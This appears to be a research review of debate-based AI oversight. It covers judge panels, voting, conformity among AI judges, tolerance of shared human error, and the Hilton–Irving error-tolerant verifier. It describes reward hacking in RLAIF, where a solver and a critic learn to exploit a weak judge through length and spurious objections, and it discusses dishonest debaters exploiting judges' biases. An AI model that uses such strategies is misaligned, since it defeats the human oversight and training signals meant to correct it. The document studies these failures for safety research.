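Carro and colleagues tested voting by reanalyzing answers they already had. They sorted 216 people into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and took each group's majority answer. Half the groups had a grounded majority, and the other half had an erroneous one. In a second version, they weighted each vote in proportion to the judge's confidence.

| Majority | Simple vote, before → after debate | Confidence-weighted vote, before → after debate |
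|---|---|---|
| Grounded (36 groups) | 66.7% → 83.3% | 72.2% → 86.1% |
| Erroneous (36 groups) | 19.4% → 41.7% | 19.4% → 44.4% |
| All (72 groups) | 43.1% → 62.5% | 45.8% → 65.3% |

The overall gains are significant after correction (p = 0.028 for each), but the gains within each type of group are not. Groups with an erroneous majority gained more but were still wrong more often than right. After debate, the two types of group were 42 points apart, compared with 26 points for individual grounded and erroneous judges.

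Carro and colleagues report that voting produced the largest gains of their multi-judge protocols. Much of this follows from the arithmetic of majority voting. Among the 216 people, 43 switched to the right answer and 15 to the wrong one, a net individual gain of 13 percentage points. When each judge's chance of being right is close to 1/2, the formula for three judges turns each point of individual change into about 1.5 points of group change. A 13-point individual gain should therefore produce a group gain of about 19.5 points, and the groups gained 19.4. Voting seems to have magnified debate's effect on each judge, and it would magnify a loss in the same way.

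The grouped judges may also have been a lucky selection. Of the 324 people who read a debate, the 108 who were not in a group gained only about 5 points. That difference could be due to chance.

Weighting votes by confidence changed little, because a lone judge can overrule two others only by being more confident than both combined, which is rare. Weighted voting had the highest final accuracy of any protocol in the human study, but its lead over simple voting came from two groups out of 72.

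### Discussion after a debate

Judges who talk to each other can point out flaws that the others missed, which they can't do by voting alone. To test this, Carro and colleagues had 127 people read a debate, answer alone and then discuss it in small online groups for 3 to 10 minutes. A coordinator posted neutral prompts to encourage everyone to take part.

Reading the debate raised accuracy from 52.0% to 63.0%. Accuracy was 62.2% after the discussion, because six people had switched to the right answer and seven to the wrong one. Judges with mistaken prior beliefs were 48% accurate both before and after the discussion. Average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100.

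Another 105 people each held the discussion with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Nine people switched to the right answer and six to the wrong one, so accuracy rose by 3 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The group's confidence also rose by 5 points.

Discussion worked much better in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017), in which a live audience of 5,180 people estimated quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, then had one minute to agree on an answer in groups of five, and finally answered alone again. Individual errors shrank by 31%. The average of four groups' answers had an error 49% smaller than the average of 1,400 people's initial estimates. Answering twice did not explain this, because on questions the groups had not discussed, the averages of people's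 second answers were barely more accurate than those of their first.

The two results are compatible. The people in the audience had heard no arguments before they talked, so each could contribute something the others didn't know. The debate judges had all just read the same six short speeches, and few knew anything else about the subject.

Combining panels can also cancel errors in numerical answers in a way that it can't for verdicts. In the audience experiment, discussion made answers more alike within each group but more different between groups, so one group's overestimate could cancel another's underestimate. A single group's answer was no better than the average of five independent people's answers, and Navajas and colleagues found an advantage only when they combined several groups. If each panel chooses between two answers and is right 42% of the time, combining panels makes the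 result less accurate.

### Groups that share a bias

Panels with an erroneous majority resemble groups of people who share a political bias. George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* (2019) describes an experiment by Joshua Becker, Ethan Porter and Damon Centola. They put people in groups of only Democrats or only Republicans and asked for politically charged figures, such as the change in unemployment under Barack Obama. People saw the answers of others in their group and could revise their own. Their beliefs became 35% more accurate, and the two parties' beliefs moved closer together although the parties had no contact. The participants had a reason to be accurate, which people arguing about politics often lack.

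Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, show why individuals usually gain from such an exchange. They measure a group's error as the squared distance between its average estimate and the truth, and individual error as the average of each member's squared distance. Then

change in individual error = change in group error + change in variance

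If four people estimate a figure at 120, 140, 160 and 180 when the truth is 100, their mean squared error is 3,000. If they all move to the group's average of 150, it falls to 2,500, although that average is no more accurate than before. Pilgrim and Becker reanalyzed 2,236 group trials from six earlier papers and found that the variance of the estimates fell in 90% of them, so individuals often improved even when their group's average got worse. In the partisan experiment, the averages probably moved as well, since agreement within each party would not by itself bring the parties closer.

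This benefit can disappear when the group has to choose between two answers. If the same four people vote on whether the figure is above 130, one of them is right at first, but none are after they all move to 150. Even if the discussion brought everyone to 140, which is closer to the truth than their original average, all four would vote for the wrong answer.

In *The Crowd Classification Problem*, Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2021) found, in new data and three earlier datasets, that when people choose between two options, exchanging views tends to enlarge the initial majority whether or not it is right. This can happen even as their numerical estimates improve. Becker et al. advise groups that must decide by vote to have members judge independently. A debate judge also chooses between two options, so the results on partisan crowds are a poor guide to what a panel with a mistaken majority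 would do.

### Conformity among AI judges

Carro and colleagues could control the majority precisely in panels of AI judges, because they assigned the beliefs. One belief always outnumbered the other by a single judge, two to one or four to three. Uniform panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Diverse panels drew on five different models and gave each judge a random demographic persona. The judges read a debate, answered alone and then discussed it over three rounds. These are the results for uniform panels of three that did not have to agree:

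| Share of judges who were right | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges with the true belief | 91.2% | 97.1% | 84.7% |
| Judges with the false belief | 10.9% | 3.9% | 15.3% |
| All judges on grounded-majority panels | 64.3% | 66.8% | 68.7% |
| All judges on erroneous-majority panels | 37.9% | 34.2% | 31.3% |

Debate pushed judges toward their assigned beliefs, as it had when Claude judged alone. Discussion then pulled them toward the majority on their panel. This narrowed the gap between judges with true and false beliefs but widened the gap between the two types of panel. Overall accuracy stayed at about 50%.

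Judges in the minority after the debate changed their answer during discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 54% and 5%, and the share of panels with the right answer fell from 49% to 44%, a net loss of 19 panels. Part of that fall may come from the scoring, because Carro and colleagues marked about 16 panels wrong for never reaching a consensus.

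Whether correct or mistaken minorities gave way more easily depended on the type of panel:

| Panel | Grounded minority judges who dropped the right answer | Erroneous minority judges who adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, three judges | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Uniform, seven judges | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Diverse, three judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Diverse, seven judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Carro and colleagues suggest that falsehoods may persuade uniform panels more than truths do, contrary to the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They also offer a less troubling explanation, that judges given a false belief may hold to it more firmly. The evidence for any difference within uniform panels is weak once they correct for multiple tests. The difference between uniform and diverse panels is clear with seven judges (p < 0.001) but not with three (p = 0.21).

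Discussion raised the accuracy of judges on diverse seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3% but slightly lowered accuracy on uniform panels. The diverse panels had started at 61.3% before the debate, so about half of their gain made up for a drop during it.

It isn't clear that diversity caused the improvement. The diverse panels varied both the models and the personas, so either could be responsible. They also started out more accurate than the uniform panels, and their erroneous judges followed the assigned belief less closely than those in any other condition. Some of the other models may have been better judges than Claude, or less likely to follow an assigned belief. Uniform panels of each model would have helped settle this, but all the uniform panels used Claude.

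Voting without discussion did not significantly improve the AI panels either. After debate, simple majorities were right 54% of the time with three judges and 56% with seven. Seven-judge panels with an erroneous majority were right only 21% of the time. Weighting votes by confidence, on a scale that let confident minorities win more often, raised their accuracy to 43% but lowered that of grounded-majority panels from 92% to 81%. Carro and colleagues did not test voting on diverse panels.

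### Track record or diversity

If voting magnifies whatever accuracy judges already have, the obvious solution is to choose better judges. Suppose that half of the candidates are grounded and half erroneous, and that their accuracies are those found after debate, 70.2% and 44.4% respectively. Each candidate judges ten debates with known answers on the same topic, and passes by getting at least six right. About 85% of the grounded candidates would pass, but only 25% of the erroneous ones. If judges' errors were independent, a panel of three drawn from those who passed would be right about 71% of the time, compared with 61% for a panel drawn from all the candidates. That 10-point gain is much larger than any gain from mixing beliefs in the same calculation.

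However, the test requires known answers, and people need oversight protocols most when nobody knows the answer. Researchers could test judges on topics that experts have settled, but that would mainly measure how well the judges weigh arguments, a useful skill, rather than whether their beliefs about the unsettled topic are true.

An organization could select judges without knowing any correct answers by favoring those who give the same answer when asked twice, who are confident, or who agree with other judges. But a person with a firm false belief can be consistent and confident, and can also agree with other judges if the belief is common. Selecting for general traits is more promising. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* compares politically balanced crowds with crowds selected for analytic thinking or political knowledge, traits that earlier research had linked to telling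 true news from false. But it measures the crowds' success by their agreement with professional fact-checkers, so it too relies on someone who can find the answer.

To choose judges with diverse beliefs, an organization only has to know that people disagree, not who is right. In the calculation with human judges, mixed panels were right 54% to 68% of the time, while uniform panels were right either 42% or 79%. An organization that can't tell which belief is true may reasonably prefer mixed panels, which are about as accurate on average and avoid the worst result. Some theorists also recommend varied juries because a dishonest debater would find it harder to exploit a weakness that only some of the judges have.

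Diverse groups can produce better work outside the laboratory too. In *The wisdom of polarized crowds*, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019) analyzed millions of edits to Wikipedia and found that politically diverse teams of editors wrote better articles than uniform or moderate teams. But a panel that votes between two answers can't improve either one the way editors can, by adding a missing fact or rewriting a biased sentence.

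Organizations can combine the two approaches by testing judges for skill on settled topics, then choosing skilled judges who disagree about the unsettled topic. They should collect votes before the judges talk to each other, since discussion made judges more confident but no more accurate in the human study and strengthened majorities in the AI panels. But organizations can assemble a mixed panel only if enough of the available judges hold the true belief.

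## When most supervisors share the error

Even if most of the available judges hold the same false belief, debate can still leave them right more often than wrong. In the study of unfamiliar technologies, judges' average accuracy with debate would fall below 50% once about 78% of them held the false belief, compared with about 35% for consultancy. Below 50% accuracy, a developer who trained an AI system on the judges' verdicts would be rewarding falsehoods more often than truths.

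Suppose a question has one true answer and one false one, and a judge picks the true one with probability p. If a model earns 1 point for the answer the judge picks and 0 for the other, then on average the true answer earns p and the false one earns 1 − p. The difference is

advantage of the true answer = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned more reward. If p is 90%, the true answer's advantage is 0.8. If p is 55%, the advantage is only 0.1, so training still favors the true answer but needs more verdicts to do so reliably. If p is 45%, the advantage is −0.1, and the model gradually learns to give the false answer. With more verdicts from the same judges, it would learn the false answer more reliably.

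A shared mistake may also teach the model more than one wrong answer. Developers often train a reward model to predict people's ratings and then use it to score new answers, so the mistake can affect questions nobody judged. In debate training, a model learns which arguments judges accept, and if it can choose its side, it also learns to choose the one they favor. *When does debate help a weak judge?* points out that rewarding a bad answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable.

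Average accuracy doesn't show how many questions judges usually get wrong. Across 100 questions, if judges are right 58% of the time on each one, training favors the true answer on all of them. If they are right 90% of the time on 60 questions and 10% on the other 40, the average is still 58%, but training favors the false answer on those 40. A shared false belief tends to produce the second pattern because it affects many related questions in the same way.

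### How many mistaken judges a protocol can tolerate

The figures of 78% and 35% come from the accuracy of human judges after each protocol, as reported by Carro and colleagues. If e is the share of judges who hold the false general belief, then

accuracy after debate = 70.2% × (1 − e) + 44.4% × e

accuracy after consultancy = 58.3% × (1 − e) + 34.4% × e

Setting each expression to 50% and solving for e gives the two tipping points. The table also shows what would happen with no protocol, using the average accuracy of grounded judges (about 65%) and erroneous judges (about 30%) before they saw any arguments.

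| Share of judges in error | No protocol | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62% | 56% | 68% |
| 35% | 53% | 50% | 61% |
| 50% | 48% | 46% | 57% |
| 78% | 38% | 40% | 50% |
| 90% | 34% | 37% | 47% |

Without a protocol, the tipping point is about 43%. Debate therefore seems to let a developer tolerate many more mistaken judges, while consultancy may slightly reduce the number it can tolerate.

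These figures are very uncertain because each of the four accuracies comes from between 32 and 48 people. The 95% range for debate's tipping point starts at about 40% and has no upper limit, since the true accuracy of erroneous judges after debate could be above 50%. In that case, even a workforce entirely of such judges would be right more often than wrong. Including the people who read a debate before a group discussion gives 324 judgments and a tipping point of about 77%, with a range that starts at about 57%. For consultancy, the data are compatible with any tipping point.

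The calculation also assumes that the same accuracies would hold on other subjects, and the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues gives a reason for doubt. Mainstream and skeptical judges were both right more than half the time after either protocol, so no mixture of the two groups would have averaged below 50%. Their general views barely predicted their mistakes. On another subject, the false belief might be harder to correct than it was for supersonic aircraft, especially if most people hold it and rarely meet anyone who disagrees.

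The debaters might change too. Carro and colleagues used a model that wasn't trained to win these debates, and they assigned it the statements to defend. They acknowledge that their results therefore describe average performance, not what would happen if a debater looked for the claims that judges evaluate worst.

### Training against a weaker judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested what happens when a model trains against a single weaker judge for many steps. They used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge replaces human raters, to train a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on difficult mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. It never changed during training, so any weakness it had could affect every reward. The researchers averaged eight sampled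 verdicts each time, which reduces random variation but not the judge's consistent mistakes.

In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether to accept it. In debate, the same model also played a critic who argued against the solution. If the solver won six of the judge's eight votes, it earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

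Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge became worse at identifying correct solutions. This is called reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn rewards without doing the task well. With a critic, the judge performed well for much longer and the solver stayed close to its best accuracy.

The solver's peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it and 77.3% when the researchers trained a model directly on the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two-point gain. A developer without correct answers couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

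An even weaker judge led to faster reward hacking, but letting the solver reply to the critic made up for this. The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments, the judge favored length, so the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but made it harder for the critic to explain real mistakes clearly. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

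These results are encouraging about mistakes that come from a judge's limited ability, but less informative about firm false beliefs. The judge in this experiment could solve about two thirds of the problems itself, and a critic could direct it to a particular step to check. A judge who believes that supersonic airliners never existed may have no such step and be left to choose between two accounts of history. When Carro and colleagues assigned AI judges a false belief, debate corrected only 13% of their wrong answers.

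For debate to correct a shared human error, a critic also has to know better than the judge. *When does debate help a weak judge?* advises developers to check this before using debate to label answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies the same use of debate, in which a weaker judge's verdict becomes the reward for a stronger model. If the model has learned a false belief from the same society as its judges, the debaters may be unable to correct it.

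### Allowing for human error in the protocol

Researchers working on debate recognized early that it depends on the quality of human judgment. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Amanda Askell argued that resolving uncertainties about human reasoning and bias requires experiments with people. Barnes and colleagues' work at OpenAI followed from a call for research on the human side of AI safety.

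A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) lists three conditions its argument needs: assurance that training has explored enough strategies, a solution to obfuscated arguments, whose flaws are too hard to find, and good human input. Debate is supposed to extend good human judgment to harder questions, so a safety case can't assume debate will also supply that judgment.

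In 2025, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving, then at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), proposed to weaken this condition. They model oversight as a verifier, a procedure that breaks a hard question into many smaller ones and puts some of those to people. Running the whole procedure would take too many resources, so a debate follows only the parts in dispute. They call the people a human oracle, H, whose answer to a question x may vary from one occasion to the next.

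Ideally, the verifier would cope with every kind of human error. It could deal with random mistakes by asking enough people, and with systematic errors by asking different questions that avoid the mistake. Hilton and Irving think this is a lot to ask. They instead start with a verifier that would be safe if people made no systematic errors, and add an assumption about how common those errors are:

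H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions x drawn from a distribution μ

Nobody has to know which questions these are. In the modified debate, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute it. Bob chooses a set of questions to reject, up to a fraction ε of the distribution. Whenever the debate reaches one of them, he can replace the human answer with any other. If both play perfectly, Alice can win only with an argument that survives errors on any such set of questions.

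For example, suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can reject the answers to ten of them. If people share mistaken beliefs about ten questions and Alice relies on those mistakes to argue for a false statement, Bob can replace those ten answers with the correct ones and win. But he can also replace correct answers with false ones, so a true statement that depends on a single human answer will lose. To win, a true statement must hold up whichever ten answers he changes.

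A list of the rejected questions could be far too long to write down. Hilton and Irving suggest saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate and asking it whether to reject each question as it comes up. Resetting Cliff after every question keeps it from changing its policy during the debate, and testing it on questions drawn from μ shows whether it rejects too many. But Cliff would need to work out a great deal in advance, which could be very hard.

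The error rate also depends on the distribution of questions. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally encounter, but trained debaters could steer toward strange questions that nearly all fall within that 1%. Developers can learn which questions come up in debates by watching trained debaters, but they may not know the natural distribution. In either case, they would still be assuming that the error rate is low.

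### The objection that ε can't be measured

A commenter on the proposal asked how anyone could choose ε by experiment. Many of the questions that matter have no known correct answers to compare with the human ones.

A reply offered two partial solutions. If researchers know μ, they can use larger teams, more expertise and more time to answer a sample of questions, then estimate how often the ordinary answers are wrong. Alternatively, they can raise ε until the protocol stops making progress on useful tasks, then lower it slightly. The reply conceded that the second option "isn't amazing".

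The first option works only for errors that the better-funded team doesn't share. If specialists and ordinary judges hold the same false belief, their answers will agree and the estimate of ε will be too low. The second option finds the largest ε that the budget allows, but the true error rate may be higher.

The commenter also worried about narrow topics, such as whether a particular computer program ever halts. The questions relevant to that program would be a tiny fraction of the questions about all possible programs, so Bob could reject them all. The same could happen with supersonic aircraft. If questions about them made up less than ε of the distribution, Alice could no longer exploit a shared belief that Concorde never flew, but she also couldn't use people's correct answers about Concorde to establish a true statement. The protocol would then reward neither the falsehood nor the truth,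 which is still better than training a model to defend the falsehood, provided that somebody notices the gap.

### Errors that survive review

Training can remove the mistakes supervisors notice and leave the ones they share. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes, and its supervisors would object to 90 of them but agree with the other 10. Training on their feedback could eliminate the 90. The model would then be much more accurate, but the supervisors would find nothing wrong with its remaining mistakes.

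*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to plans for having AI systems do research on AI safety. It focuses on "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One example is judging how much an experiment on a small model reveals about whether a more advanced one is safe. The research could contain serious errors even if no AI system was trying to sabotage it, because training would favor work that looks right to reviewers.

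Combining several pieces of evidence adds another risk. If ten papers each have an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten depend on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 20% chance of being false, they could all be wrong 20% of the time. Bowkis and colleagues point out that reviewers with the same biases and AI systems with the same training can both create this dependence.

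Debate can break a difficult judgment into smaller ones, but experts will still disagree about some of those. Bowkis and colleagues think breaking it up is useful as long as the smaller judgments are easier to get right, and they leave open how often that is true in safety research. Existing protocols also lack a good way to combine uncertain judgments that depend on each other.

When judges evaluate a trained debater, their mistakes may matter more than their average accuracy suggests. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of a 2026 paper on judge hacking, Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that robustness to the worst claims a debater could reach is crucial. They also predict that a majority vote will preserve an error most of the jury shares. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges sided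 with a debater who used a biased argument in 121 of 196 trials (62%).

Supervisors' beliefs can affect more than the rewards. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues note that people's judgments enter at every stage, from selecting training data to auditing the finished system. If the auditors come from the same population as the judges, they may approve the answers that the judges wrongly rewarded.

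Researchers disagree about whether people can manage these problems. Irving and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, debated this at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky expects that neither current human institutions nor anything close to them could align superhuman AI. Irving, now chief scientist at the organization Resolution, signaled strong disagreement.

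Their dispute went beyond judges' errors, but it affects how much a protocol like the one with Alice and Bob could achieve. In their work together, Irving and Hilton treat human error as something a protocol can tolerate if it is rare enough. Some institution would still have to decide whether it was rare enough, and if Yudkowsky is right about institutions, it could decide wrongly even if the mathematics is sound.

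### When nobody knows which group is wrong

In the experiments, researchers could label judges as grounded or erroneous because they knew the answers. A developer usually sees only that two groups of judges disagree, but can still use this to calculate a minimum error rate. If the two groups' majorities give opposite answers to a two-answer question, one must be wrong. If this happens on 30% of questions, at least 15% of the two groups' majority verdicts are wrong.

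This partly answers the objection about measuring ε. If each group were wrong on at most 10% of questions, the two could disagree on at most 20%, so a disagreement rate of 30% would disprove the assumption for at least one group. But disagreement can only establish a minimum error rate, and a safe protocol needs a maximum. Low disagreement would prove little, because two groups that never disagree could both be right every time or both be wrong every time.

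Developers can see that the two groups of judges disagree only if they keep the groups' verdicts separate. When 90% of judges are in error, the earlier calculation gives 47% of verdicts for the truth and 53% for the falsehood. A developer who saw only those totals might conclude that the questions were simply difficult. Separate figures, with 70% of verdicts correct among judges without the error and 44% among judges with it, would show that beliefs about the topic were involved.

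The direction in which judges change their minds may help show which group is right. In the study of unfamiliar technologies, both groups switched to the true answer more often than to the false one after a debate. Someone who didn't know the answers would still have seen both groups move, on balance, toward the answers that fit one of the two general beliefs. If debate favors the truth, that belief is more likely to be the true one.

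The inference depends on that condition. Judges would move the same way toward a falsehood if it had the more persuasive arguments, so a developer would first have to test the method on similar questions with known answers. The inference also fails when judges polarize. In the experiments with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, each group moved toward its own assigned belief, so an outsider could not have used the movement to work out which belief was true.

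A developer who can't tell which group is right could give each group half of the total weight, whatever its size. In the calculation for debate, this gives an accuracy of 57%, which is 10 points better than counting every judge equally if 90% of judges are wrong, but 10 points worse if 90% are right. For consultancy it gives only 46%, so it wouldn't be enough. Weighting the groups equally would also let a baseless belief held by a few people count as much as everyone else's view, so developers would have to decide which disagreements to handle this way.

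They could also leave disputed questions out of training until specialists have examined them. This avoids rewarding either group's mistakes on those questions, but it doesn't remove the mistakes both groups share, and the model may get no training on the questions where supervision matters most.

Adding AI judges may not add independent opinions. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small language models as judges, the best panel of three was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, because the top models made mostly the same mistakes. Choosing models that make different mistakes might help more, but a developer can't tell which questions each model got wrong when nobody knows the answers.

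Finding out why the groups disagree is often more useful. If they disagree because of a background assumption, as in the chess example, a separate debate about that assumption may turn up something they can check. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, judges tended to be more accurate when they relied on physical or concrete evidence, though the samples were small.

If everybody shares a false belief, there is no second group to compare with. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light waves. A panel of those physicists would have agreed with each other, however large it was. Physicists gave up the idea because of Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. A developer could similarly ask debaters what each answer predicts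 and test those predictions. But some predictions are about what an advanced AI would do in situations where it could cause serious harm, and nobody can safely test those by waiting to see what happens.
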